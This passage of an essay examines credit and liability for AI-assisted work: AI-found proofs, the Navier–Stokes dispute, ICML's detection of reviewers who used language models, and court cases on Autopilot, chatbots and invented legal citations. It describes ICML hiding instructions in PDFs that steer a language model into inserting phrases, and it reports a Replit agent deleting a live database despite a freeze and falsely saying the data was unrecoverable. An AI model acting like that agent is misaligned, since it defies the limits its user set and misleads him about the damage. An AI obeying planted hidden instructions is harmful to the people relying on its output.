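Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song were much more definite in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), posted on 23 November. If a company wants to connect a group of towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. Khanna and colleagues' method finds it without making random choices, in time that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists already had an equally fast method that used random choices and a very slightly slower one that didn't.

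Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes Khanna and colleagues as saying that the main ideas behind their result were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the result, then simplified and clarified it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, calls the problem a huge one that had been open for decades. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

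The accounts of credit in earlier sections divide this work very differently:

| Way of assigning credit | Khanna, Putterman and Song | The model | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal authorship | Authors, because they can answer for the proof | A mention in the disclosure | Nothing |
| Praise for effort and skill | Credit for checking and explaining, little for the main ideas | None, unless a model can deserve praise | Credit for a capable model, not for this algorithm |
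| But-for test | Causes of the paper | A cause of the paper | A cause of the paper |
| Shapley value | 10 or 50 points out of 100, on the assumptions below | 90 or 50 points | Nothing, unless we count it as a party |
| US copyright | Any wording they wrote themselves | Nothing | Nothing |

To calculate the Shapley value, suppose that a clear, verified algorithm is worth 100 and that the three researchers would have achieved 0 without the model. If the model would also have achieved 0 without them, because nobody else would have asked it about spanning trees, each side gets 50. If someone else would have asked, and the model would have produced a correct but barely readable proof worth 80, the researchers add 0 by joining first and 20 by joining second. Their share is the average, 10, and the model's is 90. If nobody else would have asked and we count OpenAI as a third necessary party, the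 researchers, the model and OpenAI each get a third.

The but-for test raises the same question about substitutes. Without Khanna and colleagues, the paper would not have appeared on 23 November, but another team might have got the algorithm from the same model a week later. Khanna and colleagues might not count as inventors under the conception test used in US patent law.

Clarifying a proof can be a substantial contribution. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz, who had long worked towards one of the results, complained that the writing was unclear and often named earlier work without explaining it. Software can check that such a proof is correct without anyone understanding it. Someone who makes the proof understandable deserves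 credit closer to that of a very good expositor than to that of a discoverer.

OpenAI built the model but didn't choose this problem or find this solution, so its claim to credit for the main ideas is as weak as DeepMind's claim to credit for AlphaGo's winning moves. Unless the model can deserve praise, perhaps nobody deserves credit for the central idea of a celebrated paper.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

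Unlike Khanna and colleagues, who gave credit away, people and companies competed for it in another case from 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether smooth fluid motion can break down under them. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that it can. According to the proof, a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time if a smooth outside force acts on it.

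Twelve hours earlier, according to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced that he and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had solved several closely related problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, again with an outside force acting on the fluid. The pair had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

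Buckmaster questions whether OpenAI's result drew on their unpublished work. Scientific American reports that he doesn't know how OpenAI so quickly reconstructed the details of their approach. He asked whether OpenAI's model had access to his Codex prompts, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told him it didn't. Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck wouldn't say whether training had involved user data. He also says he knew of almost nobody else working on the version of the problem with an outside force.

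OpenAI says that on 1 September it heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. It had a new, much stronger model in training, so it set agents to work on all the open problems. It gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, with and without an outside force. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. According to OpenAI, neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and the two sides' proofs differ significantly.

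OpenAI also says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. Both statements can be true if any influence came from earlier use. Buckmaster dates the pair's breakthrough to mid-August, so if the firmer denial is right, the breakthrough didn't reach the model through training. Earlier sessions might still have revealed which approach the pair were taking.

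OpenAI says its agents tried every version of the problem, which would explain why they tried the one with an outside force. The agents also solved the Euler problem without an outside force, which is some evidence that they weren't simply copying. The pair's data could still have made the model better at problems of this kind.

Even on OpenAI's account, the pair's work was a but-for cause of a proof on 5 September if the company wouldn't have started when it did without the rumour, which it later traced to them. Few people would credit them with the proof on that basis alone, because someone encouraged by the news that a problem has been solved still has to solve it.

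The two sides also disagree about how to share the announcement. OpenAI says that, when it still believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, it offered a joint announcement recognising their priority. Buckmaster says OpenAI also suggested that he alone write the paper presenting its result, acknowledging that an OpenAI model had found it. He declined; if he had agreed, his name would have been on a proof he had no part in finding.

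Both sides used models for much of the work, but neither proposed that a model should get the prize. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize itself, and it recognises the pair's priority on the Euler problem with an outside force. Buckmaster gives much of the credit to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed the strategy he and Alpöge followed. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's result also relied heavily on their work. Dividing the credit only between the humans and AI systems in each team would leave out Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

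Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asks whether researchers can safely use the leading AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. A company that sells tools to mathematicians and also tries to solve their problems competes with its own customers, whereas the billing agent's developer has no interest in claiming the module. The company also holds most of the records needed to settle a dispute.

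### Facts that only the parties have

In both cases, the facts about who did what come mainly from people with something to gain or lose. Khanna and colleagues' statement is fairly credible because it weakens their claim to credit. They could still be mistaken about how little they did. People who try several approaches with a model may forget that they rejected the bad ones, and people are poor at remembering where an idea came from, even after a week.

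OpenAI has a commercial reason to emphasise how much its system did, but its own account includes several human decisions. Its researchers added some easier problems to the list, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the success with Euler, and passed useful insights between groups. Its admission about de-identified data is more persuasive than its denials because the admission weakens its position. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair its prompts, which would reveal what people asked the agents to do but not what the model had learned in training. An independent investigator would need the training records to establish that.

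A single case can show that something is possible, such as three experts signing a paper whose main ideas they attribute to a model. Under COPE's rule, those experts are the paper's only possible authors. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, or whether researchers who admit it resemble those who don't. Well-known cases are also a poor sample of ordinary research, because they become well known through famous results or disputes.

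### The ICML rejections

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a way to detect AI use without relying on self-reports. Researchers disagreed about whether reviewers should use language models, so the organisers announced two policies in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025). According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, the strict policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Reviewers who strongly preferred the permissive policy did not have to follow the strict one.

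Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how they caught people who broke the strict policy:

1. They made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling a language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match.

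The conference organisers found 795 violations, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing on behalf of their own submissions, and the conference rejected all 497 of those papers. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001, so the evidence that these reviewers used a language model is very strong.

Finding the hidden phrases in a review doesn't show who judged the paper, and Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer who studies a paper, writes careful objections, and then gives a model the objections and the PDF to improve the English could be detected through the hidden phrases. Another reviewer might let a model find all the objections and then reword them, leaving out the odd phrases. This second reviewer would escape detection despite delegating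 far more of the judgement.

The rejections are easier to defend as a penalty for breaking a promise, since these reviewers had all agreed not to use a model. But a rejection also affects a paper's other authors, who may have had nothing to do with the review. The conference would have to question the reviewers to find out who made the judgement. Ye suggests "judgment ownership checkpoints", at which reviewers must explain and defend particular decisions, such as whether a paper is original. These would test the right thing, but they would take much more work than searching for two phrases.

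### What it costs to admit AI help

People who disclose AI use have reason to expect less credit. Earp and colleagues' participants gave Robin less credit for a post written with a standard language model, and the journalists in Chinese newsrooms did not disclose their AI use because they feared a similar penalty.

Ye describes a "dark forest of effort", in which workers conceal how they produced their own work and see only the finished work of others. A journalist who secretly uses AI may therefore think that colleagues manage without it, which makes admitting to using it seem even riskier. The newsroom also loses the chance to agree on which uses are acceptable.

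Disclosure is rare in medical research too. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a blog summary of two research letters, reports disclosure rates of 3.3% to 5.7% for manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network and BMJ journals, and says these are probably too low. At the JAMA Network journals, the most common disclosed use was correcting or refining language (68%). Authors may find this easier to admit than getting a hypothesis from a chatbot.

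Fear of losing credit is only one possible reason that authors don't disclose their use of AI. In *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, Heaton (2026) reports that 74% of surveyed researchers were unclear about when to disclose. Oxford University Press changed its guidelines in response, and *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) announced further changes in December. Other authors may forget. A journal could separate these explanations by promising randomly chosen authors that editors and reviewers wouldn't see their disclosures until after the decision. If those authors disclosed more often than the others, fear was probably part of the reason.

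Under the present rules, an author who discloses AI use is certain to lose some credit, while one who hides it risks a misconduct finding only if somebody discovers it. Harsher penalties may just lead people to hide it better. Ye would let people disclose AI help without immediate sanction. Disclosure could still reduce credit, since a researcher whose reasoning came from a model should get less. But it is unfair for people who did the thinking themselves to lose standing merely for mentioning a chatbot.

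Researchers probably lose less credit by admitting AI help in fields where everyone assumes it. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a post from 25 November 2026, Aaronson describes a theorem about quantum computing that Yupan Liu had just proved with AI's help. In 2025 it would have been one of the year's top results in its field, and the use of AI would have seemed remarkable. By the time of the post, the AI use didn't "even raise an eyebrow", but Aaronson had to remind himself that the theorem had appeared at all. Researchers in such a field can admit using AI with little loss of credit, but they may get less credit even for a theorem they proved alone.

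## Who answers when an AI agent acts on partial instructions

Researchers who put their names on a paper agree in advance to answer for it, but when an AI agent overcharges customers or deletes a database, often nobody has agreed to answer for the choice that caused the problem. Courts then have to rely on general liability rules, most of which are much older than AI.

### The legal tools

In a negligence case, courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. The defendant need not have foreseen the exact mistake. A defendant who didn't know which rounding rule the agent would pick therefore has a weak defence if competent engineers know that billing code often rounds badly.

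The firm would be liable for the engineer's careless review under the rule that employers pay for their employees' wrongs. The rule fits the agent less well because software can't legally commit a wrong, so a claimant would have to show that the firm or one of its staff was careless in using the agent.

The main question in a product liability claim is whether the product was defective. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes the two tests that Florida courts use. One is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. For a coding agent, the alternative might be one that asks about rounding before it writes billing code.

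The overcharged customers may not need any of these rules, because they could demand a refund under their contracts. Negligence and product liability matter more to people who have no contract with the firm, and product liability usually covers injuries and damaged property rather than lost money.

### Percentage fault and joint liability

When two parties are liable for the same harm, the law can limit each to its share of the fault, or it can let the victim collect the full amount from either one, which is called joint and several liability. Suppose customers lose $100,000, a court finds the employer 60% at fault and the developer 40%, and the developer is bankrupt. The customers can collect $60,000 from the employer under the first rule and $100,000 under the second.

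| | Percentage fault | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Employer pays the customers | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer pays the customers | $0 | $0 |
| Customers go without | $40,000 | $0 |
| Employer can claim from the developer | $0 | $40,000, which it probably won't get |

If both companies can pay, they pay $60,000 and $40,000 under either rule. The rules differ when one party is bankrupt, is out of reach or has already settled. Percentage fault then leaves the loss with victims who did nothing wrong, while joint liability puts it on whichever defendant has money, even if that defendant was only slightly to blame.

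Florida mostly divides liability by percentage of fault. Under the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), courts must enter judgment in a "negligence action" according to each party's percentage. HPY Law's *How Settlement Credits Work* explains that the term includes claims for strict liability and defective products. Florida juries therefore have to compare one party's carelessness with another party's defective product.

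### A distracted driver and Autopilot

A federal jury in Miami made that comparison in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025). In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside a parked SUV when the car hit it. Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

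The plaintiffs said the car lacked three features: a block on using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also called the name "Autopilot" misleading, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame.

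The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports compensation of $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant, so nobody will pay the other $86.4 million under this verdict. Under joint liability, the plaintiffs could have collected the whole $129 million from Tesla, less whatever McGee had paid them. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

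The effect of a 33% share of fault also depends on who is suing. Marquette Law School points out that a driver who was 67% at fault and sued Tesla for his own injuries would recover nothing in most states. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so this rule didn't affect them.

The jury probably thought that McGee had behaved worse, though juries don't explain their percentages. It can't have relied only on whether each party was necessary to the crash, because if the crash required both McGee's inattention and a missing feature, the Shapley value would give each party half the blame.

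In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, which supports Tesla, argues that the missing features weren't standard in 2019 and that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for imaginary hazards. It also says McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. A coding agent that asked about every unstated detail would pose a similar trade-off, because engineers might start approving its suggestions without reading them.

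The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), another supporter of Tesla, objects to punishing a company when the jury put most of the fault on somebody else. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The argument for a cut depends partly on which compensation the court counts, because the punitive damages are 4.7 times Tesla's share but only about 1.6 times the whole amount.

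*Benavides* is useful because a jury divided fault between a user and a developer. But Tesla expected McGee to watch the road continuously, while people use AI agents so that they don't have to watch. A jury might assign a user less than 67% of the fault if the developer had advertised that the agent could work unsupervised.

### A chatbot and a refund

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 in Canadian dollars. Air Canada then refused a refund because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to in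 its answer, didn't allow applications after travel.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and he rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

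Rivers didn't need the rule about employers, because he found that Air Canada itself had been negligent. The case resembles the billing story, since a customer lost money through a detail that nobody at the company had chosen. But it is a small-claims decision in which the airline gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked, so it offers little guidance on what care a company must take. It also involved only two parties, so it doesn't cover how a court would divide the loss if another company had supplied the chatbot, in which case Air Canada might have tried to recover the $812.02 from that company.

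### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have dealt far more often with lawyers who use AI to write filings that cite cases that don't exist. The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed about 712 decisions on invented material by late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill AI (2026) reports that it listed 2,184 by 10 October 2026.

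Judges can usually decide easily who is responsible, because a lawyer has signed the document. In a California case that ended in a $7,500 penalty, the court said the lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its content whether or not AI was involved (Bloomberg Government, *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse*, 2025). The Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered lawyer Heather Hersh to pay $2,500 for failing to check a brief that AI had largely drafted and for not being forthcoming about it afterwards.

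But signing doesn't always lead to punishment. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), five Butler Snow lawyers signed a motion containing invented citations, which one of them, Matthew Reeves, had got from ChatGPT. Judge Anna Manasco found three of the five responsible and removed them from the case. She didn't sanction the firm, because she thought it had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct, according to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. By contrast, good policies wouldn't excuse a firm from paying damages it owed for an employee's negligence.

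Failing to catch an error is much less serious than making it, but some judges also criticise opposing lawyers for not noticing invented citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't checked an opponent's citations, the ABA Journal reports. In a California case, the judges denied the opposing side a financial award partly because it had not alerted the court to the invented citations.

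### An agent that ignored a freeze

These lawyers and Air Canada failed to check what an AI system wrote, but in July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin had no chance to check before an agent acted. He was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. By his account, it then deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives and companies, and told him that he couldn't restore the data, though he found that he could.

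Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, promised a refund, and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones. Lemkin lost time, and Replit gave up some revenue and had to improve its product, but no court divided the blame. Lemkin described the incident to a large audience online, and a less prominent customer might have had more trouble getting a refund.

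The billing engineer forgot to mention rounding, whereas Lemkin stated the limit that mattered, but only in words. The agent was still technically able to delete the data, and Replit was in a better position than Lemkin to remove that ability. But anyone who lets an experimental agent work on a live database without a tested backup takes an obvious risk.

### California and the European Union

California has barred the argument that Rivers found in Air Canada's defence. Under Section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

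The section still lets a defendant raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". The billing engineer's employer couldn't argue that the agent overcharged people on its own, but it could argue that the developer was mostly at fault or that no reasonable firm would have foreseen the problem. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, an analysis of the bill that became the law, lists the California Federation of Labor Unions among its supporters and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

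The section doesn't define "entity", but it would make little sense to ban the defence and then let a defendant assign 40% of the fault to the software. On the natural reading, people and organisations must divide all the fault among themselves. The claimant still has to prove a case against at least one of them, so the law doesn't guarantee compensation when everyone took care.

The EU's new rules make it easier to recover the whole loss from one company, but only for some kinds of harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. These are the main provisions for AI agents:

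- Software counts as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.
- A manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof that it was careless. A court must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, and whether it keeps learning after its release.
- Companies liable for the same damage can each have to pay all of it, and can then seek contributions from one another.
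- Another party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the victim's own fault can.
- If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has required, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defendant can try to rebut this.

The fourth provision would reverse Florida's result on facts like those in *Benavides*. If the car was defective, its manufacturer would owe the bystanders full compensation however badly the driver behaved. It could then try to recover some of the money from the driver under national law.

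The overcharged customers would probably get nothing under the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional property and data. The directive doesn't cover overpaying a bill or losing a business database like Lemkin's, but a family could claim if an agent deleted their photographs. All of these people may still have claims under contract or ordinary national law, which the directive leaves in place.

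### Four levels of direction

Most of these rules depend on what each party could reasonably have foreseen or prevented, and that changes with how much the user specified. The table compares four levels of instruction.

| Direction | User | Deploying firm | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact steps | Can foresee what the steps will do, and can change them | Can foresee that staff make mistakes, and can require tests | Can find out how often the agent departs from its instructions, and can reduce this |
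| An approved plan | Can foresee problems that the plan reveals, and can reject it | Can give reviewers enough time and choose people with the right expertise | Can make plans show important choices, and can stop the agent from departing from them |
| A goal with limits | Can foresee that the agent will fill gaps, but often not how | Can enforce limits by restricting what the agent can access | Can foresee common gaps, and can make the agent ask about them |
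| Standing authority | May not know that a task is under way | Can foresee the kinds of error to expect, and can monitor, cap or suspend the agent | Can see failures across many customers, and can warn them or fix the agent |

If the engineer tells the agent to round every charge up, and it does, the engineer chose the rule that overcharged people. If the engineer tells it to round to the nearest cent and it rounds up anyway, the developer is more to blame, although the engineer would have found the error with a simple test.

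A user who approves a plan has a real choice only about what the plan contains. A plan to "calculate charges, apply discounts and create invoices" leaves out rounding, just as the engineer's instruction did. If the plan included "round each charge up to the next cent", an engineer who approved it would have much less excuse.

The original billing instruction set a goal with no limits. Adding limits would help only with dangers the engineer had thought of. The firm could reduce other dangers without predicting them. For example, it could have the agent's module calculate last month's bills and compare the totals with what customers paid.

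If the agent has standing authority, it might pick up billing requests and release its own code with no engineer involved. The important human decisions are then to grant that authority and to leave it in place. Air Canada's chatbot worked roughly this way, since nobody at the airline approved each answer. The firm that grants the agent this authority can foresee that some of its code will be wrong, even if it can't foresee a particular rounding rule.

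The developer's knowledge also becomes more important at this level. If the agent writes a bad rounding rule once in a thousand modules, a firm that builds five modules a year probably won't see one before it causes harm, but a developer whose agent has built a million modules could find about a thousand. If the developer knows about the problem and doesn't warn its customers, it has a much weaker claim that the firm should have been more careful.

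As instructions get vaguer, responsibility should therefore shift from the person who gave them to those who decided what the agent could do without being told to. This shift shouldn't be automatic, because a user who keeps an instruction vague in the hope that the agent will cheat, as some participants in the die-rolling experiments may have done, foresees the harm.

### Moral crumple zones

Blame often stays with the nearest person even when control has moved elsewhere. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

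One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane. But automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then suddenly returned control to them when the instruments were unreliable. Blaming only the pilots draws attention away from the design that put them in that position.

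A person who gets the blame is a crumple zone only if they had little real control. A lawyer does have control, since they can look up a citation in a few minutes and can refuse to sign. McGee could have kept his eyes on the road, though the plaintiffs reasonably argued that a system that needs an attentive driver should check that the driver is paying attention. Blaming the operator also partly failed in *Benavides*, since Tesla has to pay unless it wins its appeal.

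Whether the billing engineer deserves the blame depends on facts the story leaves out. If the engineer had a free afternoon and chose to spend 20 seconds on the review, the blame is fair. If the employer expected 40 approvals a day and had disciplined people for slowing down, the engineer had the formal power to stop the module but little practical chance to use it. A court could still make the employer pay for the engineer's negligence, so the engineer might not lose money but could lose a job or a reputation. The firm might replace the engineer and keep the quota.

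### Making someone answerable in advance

The judgement checkpoints that Ye proposes for peer review could also settle in advance who answers for other kinds of work. The person named must explain and defend the judgement and take responsibility for corrections. In journalism, Ye suggests checkpoints for how a story frames the facts and for the risks of publishing it. An institution needs only a short list of the decisions that matter, not a record of every prompt.

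For the billing module, one checkpoint could require the engineer to name the rounding rule and explain why the firm's contracts allow it. This would catch the overcharging more reliably than a general request to approve the code, because the engineer would have to find the rule to answer. But somebody has to know to put rounding on the list, and Ye hasn't tested the proposal.

Court filings offer some indirect evidence. A signature already makes a named lawyer responsible for a filing, which lets judges assign blame quickly but hasn't stopped lawyers from citing invented cases. We can't tell from the growing database of these cases whether the rule deters anyone, because more lawyers are using AI and more judges are looking for mistakes. But Ye would require much more than a signature. A lawyer can sign a filing without reading it, but one who had to state what each cited case decided would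 soon discover if any didn't exist.

Checkpoints could also create new moral crumple zones. If a firm names the engineer as the owner of the rounding rule but allows no time to study the contracts, it has only decided in advance whom to blame. An owner needs enough time and information, and the power to say no without being punished.

Approval steps have a similar problem. Artigliere (2025), a retired judge, points out in *When AI Policies Fail*, an account of *Johnson v. Dunn*, that Butler Snow had written AI policies and an AI committee, and the invented citations still reached the court. Frequent approvals are also slow. If an agent runs 400 commands and a person spends 20 seconds on each, the approvals take more than two hours, and by the end the person is probably clicking without reading. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting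 data, sending money or releasing code to customers. Such a step would have helped Lemkin if the software had enforced it.

Action logs are mainly useful after harm has occurred. The developer or the deploying firm usually holds this evidence. Under the EU directive, a company that withholds its logs when a court requires them risks a presumption that its product was defective, which gives it a reason to keep them and hand them over. According to Marquette Law School, there were suggestions at the *Benavides* trial that Tesla had deleted crash data its cars would normally keep. Ye warns that detailed records can also become a means of surveillance or a crude measure of effort. A firm could reduce these risks by logging everything the agent does but, for the engineer, only the decisions made at checkpoints.

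Insurance is the only one of these remedies that pays people when everybody was careful. It suits cases where there may be a responsibility gap, because an insurer can compensate customers without first deciding who deserves blame. If a bad rounding rule appears in one module in a thousand and costs $100,000, the expected loss is $100 per module, which a firm could easily afford to insure.

But a firm with insurance has less reason to check its agent's work unless checking lowers the premium. If a careful review halved the risk, it would save $50 per module on average, but the insurer would get that saving if it charged careful and careless firms the same price. To price the difference accurately, insurers would need to know which firms use checkpoints and how often their agents fail, and they may not have enough data. They also need liability to be reasonably predictable. The American Property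 Casualty Insurance Association, which represents insurers, joined the Chamber of Commerce in a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that verdicts like the one in *Benavides* make liability "massive" and "unpredictable". An insurer that can't estimate its losses may charge a high premium, limit what it will pay, or refuse to cover AI agents at all.
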